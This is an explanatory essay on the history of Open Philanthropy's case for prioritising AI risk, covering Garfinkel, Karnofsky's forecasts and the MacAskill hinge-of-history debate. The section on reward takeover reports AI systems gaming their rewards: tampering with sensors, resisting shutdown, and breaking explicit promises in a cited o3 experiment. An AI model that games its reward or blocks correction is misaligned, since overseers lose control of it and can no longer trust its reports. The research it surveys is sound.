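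*Superintelligence* first drew Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), into the field. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said he thought a large fraction of machine learning researchers disliked the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but that hardly any had written a detailed rebuttal.

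He thought they could still have good reasons. Arguments about unfamiliar machines that use vague concepts like "intelligence" and "goals" are hard to refute even when they are wrong. Zeno's paradox, an ancient Greek argument that motion is impossible, is obviously wrong, but by Garfinkel's account nobody could explain the mistake very clearly until about 1900, when mathematicians had better concepts. He therefore gave some weight to researchers' intuitive doubts, especially because people who knew more about machine learning seemed more likely to have them. Open Philanthropy gave such doubts too little weight when it treated the lack of a good rebuttal as a sign that experts hadn't engaged.

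Garfinkel also noticed that people who already cared about AI risk often kept quiet about gaps in the arguments. They assumed that someone more expert had filled the gaps in a private document, and they took the arguments' popularity as a sign that others had checked them. Open Philanthropy's appeals to reasons it couldn't easily summarise must have encouraged this.

### What Garfinkel found

His first objection was that the classic arguments assume a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world until a machine with roughly human abilities suddenly appears. He expected AI to take over tasks gradually, so people would see small failures before large ones, and he put the chance of a very large jump at under 10%. AI has since advanced much as he described, through a long series of increasingly general systems that people used along the way. This objection weakens the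 cause report less than it weakens Bostrom's argument, since Open Philanthropy had listed the speed of progress as uncertain.

He also denied that engineers first make a machine intelligent and then choose its goals. If they train a cleaning robot by rewarding it for removing dust, it will throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions, and nobody will want to use it. To build a robot that anyone would call capable, they must also teach it what people want from a clean house. Work on good aims therefore can't fall too far behind work on intelligence, because useful products depend on both.

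Garfinkel's reply directly challenges the claim that an AI's knowledge would advance faster than its values, and events have mostly supported him. AI companies found that language models became much better assistants after being trained on people's judgments of their answers. But Garfinkel saw a gap in his reply. Engineers might train a city-planning AI well enough that its plans look sensible while its aims are still subtly wrong, and the harm from a bad city plan is much harder to spot than a torn cushion. Later accounts of misalignment focus on such hidden flaws.

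Third, he disputed the inference that advanced AI will probably be dangerous because most possible goals are dangerous. He pointed out that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows have at least one open, but nobody expects to fly in such a plane. What matters is how people choose among the possible designs. He thought gradual progress would help them choose well, since they would notice dangerous behaviour early.

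Garfinkel compared the classic arguments to a mathematical proof with missing steps, whose conclusion may still be true. His own estimate of the chance of an existential accident had dropped roughly tenfold, but he still thought the world spent far too little on AI safety and governance. He said that less money had ever been spent on such work with the long term in mind than on making and marketing the 2017 film *The Boss Baby*, and that the field deserved at least five times the film's budget.

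His work is better evidence about the arguments than the silence was. Open Philanthropy was right to suspect that few people had examined the arguments closely, but they looked weaker under closer examination.

### What a donor could do

The Future of Life Institute had already asked researchers for proposals, and Open Philanthropy drew on its list of research topics. Computer scientists could work on proving that a program meets its specification, checking that the specification is what people want, protecting systems from tampering, and keeping humans in control of running systems. Lawyers, ethicists and economists could study autonomous weapons, job losses and liability for accidents.

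Amodei and Steinhardt suggested more specific technical work. They wanted systems that learn values instead of relying on programmers to write them down, detect when their own predictions are unreliable, keep working when circumstances change, and make decisions people can understand. They also wanted better user interfaces. Both advisers found it intuitively plausible that success on some of these problems would reduce the danger, but nobody could show that it would.

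Timing was a serious difficulty. The funder thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so later researchers, who would understand them better, might make early work redundant. But many researchers in the survey gave a 10% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would arrive within ten years, and a mature research field takes years to build. Some of the work might also help with nearer problems such as surveillance, even if it did nothing for the distant ones.

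Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to advocate regulation, because people did not understand the risks or the policy options well enough. It recognised that funding the field might still lead to bad regulation, but guessed that funding was more likely to reduce that risk, since governments might regulate AI whatever donors did, and careful study could improve their rules. Open Philanthropy thought technical research was especially unlikely to lead to regulation, because the public would see less need for rules if computer scientists seemed to be dealing with the risks.

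The case for studying policy before campaigning for it was reasonable in 2015. The guess about technical research is much more doubtful, because lawmakers may well become more eager to regulate a danger when the scientists who know most about it start to take it seriously.

### Who else was working on it

Very few people were working on AI risk. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and FHI had a budget of about £700,000, or roughly $1 million, in 2013. FHI also studied other threats to humanity, so it spent less than this on AI. Open Philanthropy also listed the Future of Life Institute, a centre at Cambridge and a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, but all three were too new to have published figures.

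The largest donor was Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015 for the Future of Life Institute to distribute as research grants. That was about five times the combined annual income of MIRI and FHI. The institute received about 300 applications requesting a total of nearly $100 million. A new donor would therefore have had plenty of proposals to choose from, though the applicants didn't necessarily fear a catastrophe and their projects weren't necessarily good.

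### Open questions

Open Philanthropy ended the report with questions it wanted to research further. It wanted a better idea of how soon advanced AI might arrive, which technical research would help most, and who should do it. It asked whether a donor could build up the field by paying for PhDs and fellowships, what policy work could do about weapons and misuse, and whether funders could borrow methods from work on nuclear weapons and international peace. It also asked whether misuse or loss of control was the larger risk. It did not yet have an answer, although the report gave far more space to loss of control.

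## The 2016 case for making AI risk a priority

Nine months after the cause report, Open Philanthropy decided to put more senior staff time into AI in 2016 than into any other cause. Karnofsky explained why in two posts on 6 May. In the first, he argued that AI might transform the world within 20 years. In the second, he argued that a donor could do something useful about the dangers. He wasn't sure Open Philanthropy would find very large grants to make that year, and he promised a formal review of the decision in about a year.

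### Transformative AI

Karnofsky defined transformative AI twice. Roughly, he meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that becomes the main cause of such a change.
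- It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of the world's work as measured by wages. It would have to do them unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
- It is itself the technology that drives the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The first two descriptions are about what AI systems could do, whether or not anyone has yet used them that way. AI could therefore meet the detailed definition before the economy had changed much, although Karnofsky thought that any AI that met it would quite likely cause a change as large as the one in the rough definition.

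Karnofsky preferred the term "transformative AI" to "superintelligence", which Bostrom uses for a mind far better than humans at virtually everything, and to "artificial general intelligence", a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Both of those terms require very broad abilities, so they exclude the narrower scientific systems that, according to the cause report, might transform the world first. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems because their risks and benefits might differ from those of a superintelligence. Including them also made it more likely that transformative AI would arrive early, since there are more ways to build something transformative than to reproduce every human ability.

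"Transformative AI" is a broad term. Karnofsky thought a globally catastrophic accident was plausible only with certain kinds of AI, so a 10% chance of transformative AI does not mean a 10% chance of AI that could cause such an accident.

### At least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and called this estimate moderately robust. He meant that he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. If he had thought the chance negligible, AI would still have been one of the funder's causes, but a lower priority.

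He first looked at surveys of experts. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the surveys for the funder, thought only the Müller and Bostrom survey cited in the cause report had questioned a suitable group. It went to the most cited living AI scientists. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. The mean estimates were later, at 2034, 2072 and 2168. Both 10% dates fell within Karnofsky's 20 years.

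He still had little faith in the survey. He thought most of the scientists had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate. Enthusiasts may be more willing to answer such questions, which would make the predicted dates too early. But the dates could also be too late if respondents were extrapolating from past progress and ignoring the growing investment in the field. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and the backers of OpenAI, a new AI company, had committed $1 billion.

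Muehlhauser also suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to guess 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident. The median forecast had in fact moved about a year later with each year that passed. If he was right, the surveys were better evidence of how people guess than of when AI would arrive.

Forecasts based on computer hardware were no better. The usual method was to estimate how much calculation a human brain does and work out when a computer that powerful would be affordable. By one estimate, people could already rent such a computer for about $3 an hour, while another gave a date as late as 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to thought software would be the harder part. He concluded that people knew very little about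 when such machines would arrive. He thought there was a 70% chance that it would take between 10 and 120 years.

### The unpublished list

Karnofsky relied much more on Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three early-career AI researchers who were close friends of his. (Olah later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei.) With three other young researchers, they were compiling a list of "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine.

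The list mattered because people disagreed about how AI would progress. Many people Karnofsky talked to assumed that each mental ability needs its own method, so a machine scientist would need separate breakthroughs for reading papers, choosing good questions and designing experiments. Others thought the brain might reuse a few general methods for almost everything, so a handful of discoveries could produce many abilities at once. Karnofsky thought the evidence from neuroscience and AI was compatible with either view.

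Results from deep learning had begun to favour the second. In an image recognition contest, the best team's error rate had dropped from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The same general approach had improved speech recognition, produced programs that learned to play Atari games and, two months before the posts, helped a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs of this kind might be enough for transformative AI.

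He concluded from his conversations with the researchers that the number of core problems wasn't clearly large, that several might have the same solution, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where people could already name several difficult steps, some slowed by long experiments and regulation. The researchers' estimates, taken together, pointed to a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

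This is suggestive evidence, but as Karnofsky acknowledged, researchers can't list obstacles they haven't thought of. The group was also small, and its members were willing to put a lot of unpaid work into speculating about advanced AI, so they probably found it more plausible than their colleagues did. Still, the idea that a few general methods would accomplish a lot was a very good guess, as the range of things language models can now do shows.

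### False alarms and Pascal's mugging

AI researchers had been wrong before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978.

Muehlhauser read several histories of the field for Open Philanthropy and tracked down the original predictions. He found that the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A second wave of hype in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Even in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% thought they would take more than 50.

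Karnofsky concluded that one period of false alarms was not much of a reason to dismiss researchers in 2016. That seems fair, but he also thought there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the early forecasts at the time. Talking at length to capable researchers, his main method in 2016, could easily have misled him in 1960. This is a reason to discount what his advisers told him, though an estimate as low as 10% already allows for some error.

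Karnofsky also considered whether such an extreme event needed much stronger evidence, and replied that changes of this size had happened twice in the last 10,000 years, including once in the last 300. But two events in 10,000 years would suggest only about a 0.4% chance in any given 20 years. He argued that each of these changes had sped up innovation and so arguably made another more likely, but nobody knows by how much. Most of the 10% estimate therefore had to come from evidence about AI itself.

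Karnofsky had once accused the Singularity Institute's supporters of Pascal's mugging, so he had to explain why he wasn't now doing it himself. He agreed that nobody should call a probability high merely because they can't prove it is low. But he argued that his investigation could have reached a different conclusion if the list of problems had been long and varied, or if his advisers had given much lower odds. He also thought he could tell a 10% chance from a smaller one. He gave meat from stem cells, for example, no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

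This is a good answer about the arrival of transformative AI, but the case also depends on how likely a catastrophe would then be and whether donors could prevent it. He had no comparable investigation of either question.

### Accidents and misuse

In the second post, Karnofsky applied the funder's three tests, starting with importance. He expected AI to do far more good than harm, for instance through better medical diagnosis, safer cars and faster science. But he thought two kinds of danger could become global catastrophes.

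Misuse risk is the danger that people will use AI for bad ends. AI might help someone develop an enormously powerful technology, and a dictator or a terrorist group might get hold of it. Karnofsky thought the possible damage was nearly limitless and might be permanent.

Accident risk is the danger of harm that nobody intended. Programmers might specify a goal that differs from the one they intend, or a system might fail to detect that its circumstances have changed. People could easily miss such problems, because bad behaviour can look like a clever solution and might appear only in complicated real situations. Companies or governments racing to use powerful AI might also skip precautions. Still, Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, since he expected people to work to prevent one. He said he could imagine changing his mind within a year.

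He gave less priority to unemployment and inequality. He expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

The division into accidents and misuse became common, but people later criticised it as incomplete. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed out that technology can do harm even when it works as intended and nobody abuses it. Some historians think railways helped cause the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. AI might similarly make governments doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack, which would tempt them to strike first in a crisis.

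Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thought apparent accidents often have deeper causes. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, its sensors had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, which better engineering alone would not have removed.

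The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to the word "accident" because it seems to excuse developers who should have known better. Several people replied that the public often blames companies for accidents, and that it is useful to distinguish harm the developers wanted from harm they didn't. They were right, and the distinction is especially useful for choosing technical research. But one of them, Steven Byrnes, agreed with Krueger that the two categories don't cover everything. For example, if two countries used AI to fight a war and everyone died in the crossfire, the AI on both sides might have followed orders, and neither country need have been malicious.

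Karnofsky mentioned races mainly as something that would make accidents more likely. The funder soon gave races a more central place. In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI, divided the dangers into misalignment and "strategic risks", which covered arms races, pre-emptive conflict and other ways that powerful governments and companies might respond to the prospect of transformative AI.

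### A system that takes over its own reward

The only technical problem Karnofsky explained in detail was that a learning system could tamper with its reward sensor and then prevent people from repairing it or shutting it down. The sensor is only a stand-in for what people want, so researchers would need to design a system that pursues a real goal in the world, even though it can observe that goal only indirectly.

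The next month, the funder's three advisers and three other researchers published a more everyday version, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They imagined an office cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess. It could disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque, which they called reward hacking. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines was unnecessary and tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise, so they proposed experiments on existing systems. Outsiders could check this part of the technical case, although a robot hiding a mess is far from a global catastrophe.

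*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later divided the problem further, separating interference with the rule that calculates the reward from interference with the information the rule receives. Karnofsky's system could do either, and preventing one might not prevent the other.

In 2016 Karnofsky didn't think these risks applied to existing AI. By 2026, reward hacking was a familiar problem. AI companies report it in the documents they publish with their leading models, and it has caused some real incidents, according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026).

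*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from Apollo Research and OpenAI that comes closer to Karnofsky's worry. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers, rewarded finishing the task, while the company's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the opposite. They then gave both copies coding tasks that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

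With a version of the model from late in training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so further training seems to have made the model much more sensitive to what it inferred the grader would reward. This supports the first half of Karnofsky's example, in which a system pursues the reward instead of the purpose behind it. The experiment didn't test the second half, in which the system stops humans from interfering with its reward.

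### Neglectedness and tractability

Karnofsky thought the cause was still highly neglected. Most of the organisations working on it were linked to effective altruism, and they employed few people with much experience in mainstream AI research. Universities gave researchers little reason to get involved. Musk had turned to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. But he acknowledged that well-funded AI companies might eventually do all the necessary work themselves.

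Tractability was the hardest test. Karnofsky had long suspected that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. He now gave this objection less weight for two reasons. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, its methods might still resemble those of 2016, and early work would matter most in that case. His advisers and others had also convinced him that there was plenty to work on, including most of the technical problems in the cause report.

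He also argued that the research might be worth funding even if it failed, because it would train people who could work on the problem later. The funder already took this patient approach to immigration and macroeconomic policy. The argument is plausible, but it makes it hard to show that the problem is intractable, since a failed project can still count as a partial success.

Dewey reported a year later that tractability looked higher, mainly because AI researchers had been easier to interest than expected. That was good evidence that Open Philanthropy could build a field, but much weaker evidence that the field could prevent a catastrophe. Dewey acknowledged that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future to see which grants help, so Open Philanthropy planned to track the growth of the field instead.

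Open Philanthropy had few grants ready to make. By September 2016 it had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, of which $5.5 million went to a new centre led by Russell at Berkeley, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

### An expected-value example

Karnofsky appealed to expected value without doing a calculation. The following one is only an illustration, and all its figures except the 10% are assumptions that he didn't make. Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and a 2% chance that it then causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. Suppose also that a programme of research would remove 0.1% of that risk. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

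10% × 2% × 0.1% × 8 billion = 16,000

If the first figure is 1%, the answer drops to 1,600. To judge either result, a donor needs to know the cost. The certain grant in *Hits-Based Giving* prevented 500 deaths for $1 million. At that rate, the research would be the better choice if it cost less than $32 million, or less than $3.2 million at the 1% probability.

Karnofsky never gave figures for the chance of catastrophe, the share of the risk that donors could remove or the cost of removing it. An estimate of any of these could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A reader could therefore accept his 10% and still not know whether AI was a better cause than malaria. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whom the funder cared about. Counting their loss would make the total much larger.

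On these figures, the research has a two-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The danger itself has a 0.2% chance of happening, which is not tiny for the death of everyone, and people often sensibly make small contributions against large dangers, as when a town hires one more firefighter. The argument is therefore less like Pascal's mugging than it may seem. However, the town has some idea how much difference a firefighter makes, while in 2016 nobody had a comparable basis for the 0.1%.

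### Publicity and other reservations

Karnofsky believed that efforts to publicise AI risk had already contributed to misleading coverage. The press often presented the subject as a quarrel about killer robots, with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking on one side and working AI researchers on the other. He feared that premature regulation might hold back useful AI systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad.

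Karnofsky was wary of paying people to study AI misuse because he worried it would give them a reason to draw as much attention to the subject as possible. He was still interested in funding independent analysis of whether regulation made sense, even if the analysts only argued against regulation.

In December 2025 Yudkowsky criticised the funder's caution in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a post on LessWrong. He imagined shouting at the passengers of a sinking ship to get to the lifeboats, while a man in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. In his view, a mild warning from a respectable source had made people less likely to listen to an urgent one.

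Others replied that the funder had taken short timelines far more seriously than almost anyone else and had spent money accordingly. Their argument about 2016 is the stronger one. Karnofsky gave 10% as a minimum, and he had no evidence that would have justified telling people disaster was imminent. But readers can easily take "at least 10%" to mean "about 10%", and he said little about how much higher the chance might be.

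He also worried about being in an echo chamber, because his closest advisers were friends from the effective altruism movement. Partly to counter this, he had 25 conversations with other researchers. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies, and most of the people he spoke to seemed broadly supportive. But most had also spent little time thinking about the risks, and the conversations were confidential and often short, so it seems about right that they made Karnofsky only slightly more confident.

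A survey published in 2017 was a better test. The organisers contacted 1,634 experts from major AI conferences and got 352 responses, which Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, considered a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion. AI Impacts, the forecasting project behind the survey, reported that respondents gave a 5% chance to outcomes roughly as bad as human extinction, so concern clearly extended well beyond Karnofsky's friends. The survey was much less help with dates, because respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level machines in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected them in 74.

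Karnofsky's other major fear was that the effort might be futile because nobody could usefully predict or plan for such a distant technology. Later work did little to reassure him. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate past forecasts of ten years or more had been, but found it difficult to learn much, partly because many were too vague to judge.

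### What an outsider could check

Karnofsky conceded that he couldn't expect to convince readers, because so much of the case rested on private conversations. Readers could look up the surveys, the hardware forecasts and the recent successes of deep learning, but he didn't think the surveys and forecasts alone justified his conclusion. For the rest of the case, they would have to trust that his advisers were strong researchers who had chosen the right problems and described their field's opinions accurately. He thought readers could reach his view of the core problems themselves only by building similar relationships with experts or becoming experts.

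One blogger tried something like this and recorded the results in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017). He spent most of July 2017 on it and talked to more than a dozen people, including Open Philanthropy advisers Amodei and Steinhardt. The interviewees' views of superhuman AI ranged from "overwhelmingly likely to go badly" to "overwhelmingly likely to go well". One eventually refused to let him publish any account of their conversation. The blogger finished unsure whether AI risk should be a high priority, and thought he would need to know far more about machine learning to decide.

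Other outsiders looked at whether mainstream institutions were worried. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls that these institutions' apparent lack of concern was a large part of why he criticised effective altruists' interest in AI in a 2015 Vox article. He thought that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. By 2026 he considered this a bad mistake, because those institutions had been much worse at predicting AI than he had assumed. Matthews now works for the funder, so he has a reason to be generous to it, but anyone can verify that most institutions failed to anticipate how far deep learning would go.

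In 2016 a sceptical reader could have accepted Karnofsky's weaker claim, a chance of at least 1%, based on public evidence. Many leading AI scientists expected human-level machines within decades, and he had found no systematic argument that such machines were centuries away. That might have been enough to justify a few million dollars of research. But readers had to rely on Karnofsky's judgement of his friends to accept 10%, and with it the decision to give AI more senior attention than any other cause.

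## The 2021 series and the claim that our time is unusual

In 2016, Karnofsky told readers they could hardly check his case without getting to know experts as he had. In 2021, he made a much larger claim in the "most important century" series, which he wrote for people with no background in the subject. He argued that the 21st century could matter more than any other in human history, because AI might bring about within decades a future that most people would expect to take centuries or millennia.

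### How the series is organised

Karnofsky began publishing the main posts in the summer of 2021 and was still adding supplements in November. Cold Takes' *"Most important century" series: roadmap* outlines an argument in 11 posts. It starts with humanity's place in the history of the galaxy and what could happen if people could copy minds, then covers economic growth and "PASTA", Karnofsky's name for AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The next four posts discuss when such AI might arrive, and two more discuss what to do about it.

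In 2016 Karnofsky began with the forecast, but the 2021 series discusses spacecraft and simulated people first. He chose this seemingly odd way to win over sceptics because he wanted to address the strangeness of such claims before anything else. He wrote that it was probably the biggest reason he had doubted them for years.

The collected PDF, *The Most Important Century*, has more than 200 pages and seven appendices. The Kindle edition costs 99 cents, the lowest price Karnofsky could set. Many of the posts summarize other people's reports and link to them for the full evidence.

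### Two claims under one title

Karnofsky used "most important" to mean more than affecting later centuries, which every century does. He claimed that people will develop technologies this century that lead to a world where human beings, at least in their present form, no longer drive events. He also claimed that whatever replaces them will build very stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. The replacement might be misaligned AI or "digital people", conscious people who exist as software. He thought it very unclear whether any of this would be good.

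The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Humans might lose their central place to something that then changes beyond recognition every few centuries. In that case, little of what people did in the 21st century would matter in the end.

Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it arrived, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in events, and if that happened, at least a 50% chance that their successors could create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying these figures gives at least about 33% for the first two steps and 17% for all three. In his summary, he put the chance that the title is true in at least one of its meanings at 15–30%.

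### Why every view is supposed to be wild

The opening post, Karnofsky's *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, includes a timeline of the galaxy from before life began to when settlements fill it. At speeds spacecraft have already reached, it would take about 1.4 billion years to get to the galaxy's outer edge, and Karnofsky thought the real expansion would be much quicker. If it began soon, people alive today would be among the first of a very large number of people who will ever live. Ours would be the one star system, out of hundreds of billions, whose inhabitants settled the rest of the galaxy.

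Karnofsky expected readers to find it far more likely that he had delusions of grandeur. He replied that the alternatives are strange too.

Karnofsky described a "conservative" view, in which humanity will eventually settle the galaxy but will take 500 years to do it, about as long as modern science has existed. It might even take 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilisation has lasted, if economies stagnate and civilisations rise and fall. He pointed out that on his chart this view looks identical to his own. If the chart covered 15 billion years and were 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel would stand for 15 million years, so a delay of 100,000 years would take up less than a hundredth of a pixel. People alive today would still belong to the tiny sliver of time before the galaxy filled up.

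The "sceptical" view is that humanity will never spread through the galaxy. Settling other planets may be impossible, or people may not want to do it, or may stop each other. Humanity may destroy itself first, though a misaligned AI that destroyed humanity might spread through the galaxy instead. Aliens might spread before us, or be hiding and ready to stop us. Karnofsky thought such possibilities added up to more than 50%, but he found it wild to be almost certain of them, because that would take great confidence about the limits of technology or what people will choose over a very long time.

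He thought the strangeness came from humanity's situation, not from anyone's opinion of it. Space travel looks feasible, yet the galaxy looks empty. This is close to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of aliens among so many stars. He favoured the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, so humanity has already taken the least likely steps towards filling the galaxy. Finding signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would count heavily against his view, he wrote, because it would suggest that something stops civilisations from spreading and would stop humanity too.

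### An unusual era or an unusual century

All this supports the idea that people live in an unusual era, but gives almost no reason to single out this century. On the conservative view, the expansion might begin in any of 1,000 centuries, and the chart looks the same whichever one it is. Karnofsky acknowledged that someone with the conservative view would feel less urgency about the present generation. But the title of the series is about a single century, and a donor deciding whether to spend money now needs to know which century it is.

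Karnofsky also uses the word "wild" in two senses. He calls his own view and the conservative one wild because they put people alive today at an extraordinary moment. The sceptical view doesn't imply this, and he calls it wild only when someone holds it with too much confidence. A sceptic who thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity never leaves the solar system isn't making a very strange claim, and that estimate isn't so far from Karnofsky's own.

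The post does succeed at the more modest task of answering a common objection. Many people reject the thesis at once because it would make their own time special. That is a bad reason if they also believe that humanity has a long future in space, because that belief already implies that their time is special.

### MacAskill's objection

The best argument against the thesis appeared before the series did. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that people now live during "the hinge of history", and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, asked whether that was true. He published a first version on the Effective Altruism Forum, as MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and a fuller one the next year, as MacAskill (2020), *Are we living at the hinge of history?*

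He had a practical reason for asking. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. People who care about the far future should therefore invest their money and leave it to successors who share their values, unless today's opportunities are exceptionally good. So he defined a time's influence as how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount directly at that time.

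MacAskill argued that, before considering any evidence, you should think of yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are yet to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If people settle even a small part of the galaxy, the chance is far smaller. To raise one in 100 million to one in ten, you would need evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A good medical trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance provides a factor of about three, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The case for living at the hinge of history consisted of informal arguments that few outsiders had examined closely.

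MacAskill thought the claim that we live at the most influential time ever, or the "hinge" of history, was "fishy". Low probability alone is not the problem, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, and nobody doubts the order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, MacAskill thought that a person who believes they live at the hinge has probably made a mistake, because such mistakes are much more common than hinges. His examples include Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin more than 2,000 years ago that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

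He also argued that donors today may know too little to try to improve the distant future directly. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and lived in a society that accepted slavery and torture. Such a person would have done more good by leaving money to people alive today than by trying to improve the distant future. People in 2200 may well think that today's donors should have left money to them.

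This second argument is a weaker objection to Karnofsky, who was mostly claiming that this century will be pivotal. A century could settle the whole future without anyone in it knowing how to help, and so be pivotal but not influential in MacAskill's sense. Karnofsky partly accepted the point, writing that people could have a huge impact "if we can make sense of the situation enough to find helpful actions".

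MacAskill also conceded that growth is unusually fast now, and that a civilisation on one planet is small enough for a few people to influence all of it. He thought the most influential people might well live within the next few thousand years. In 2019 he put the chance that they live in this century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the numbers felt made up. He found it plausible that even a 0.1% chance would justify spending a lot on the dangers.

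### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky said an argument like this came close to capturing his biggest hesitation. He answered it in August 2021 in the post *Forecasting transformative AI: What's the burden of proof?*

He began with the odds against his claim. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on whom you count as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below one in 10 million.

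Karnofsky then argued against treating all those centuries alike. For most of human history, the population was small and technology hardly advanced, but the last 10,000 years have led from the first civilisations to computers and space probes. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to start within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of starting within the next 100. Either assumption works out to about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. He admitted that this was still about 100 times too low for his thesis. The gap is actually larger, since 15–30% is 150 to 300 times 1 in 1,000.

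Karnofsky pointed to other ways in which the present is unusual, such as the speed of recent economic growth and the fact that AI research only began in the 1950s. An Open Philanthropy report had given a best guess of 20% for the chance of human-level AI by 2100, based on little more than how long people had been trying and how much effort they had put in. Multiplying that by the 50% probabilities Karnofsky assigned to two further steps gives 5% for the whole thesis, so the evidence about AI itself would only have to raise the figure about threefold.

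How heavy the burden of proof is therefore depends on the starting probability. The first step of the thesis is that a technology thousands of people are trying to build will arrive. For that step, 20% is a more reasonable starting point than one in 1,000, because a count of centuries ignores most of what is known about the technology. But the rest of the case then depends on the two 50% steps, and Karnofsky had much less research to support those.

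Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, had disputed MacAskill's starting point in the comments on the 2019 post. He argued that an event that permanently fixes the future can happen only once, so early centuries are more likely than late ones to contain it. A standard rule for events that haven't happened yet puts the chance for the next century at roughly one in 2,000, because humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries. Ord preferred to count lives rather than centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% on a slightly different version of the rule.

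MacAskill replied that by the same rule the first human should have expected a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, and that the answer depends on when you start counting. Ord said he would use the rule only where an early event rules out later ones or where nobody has any idea how many people there will be. That is a good answer for extinction and permanent dictatorships, but the problem of the starting date remains. Ord's 5% is also the chance of a decisive event, not the chance that anyone can do something about it.

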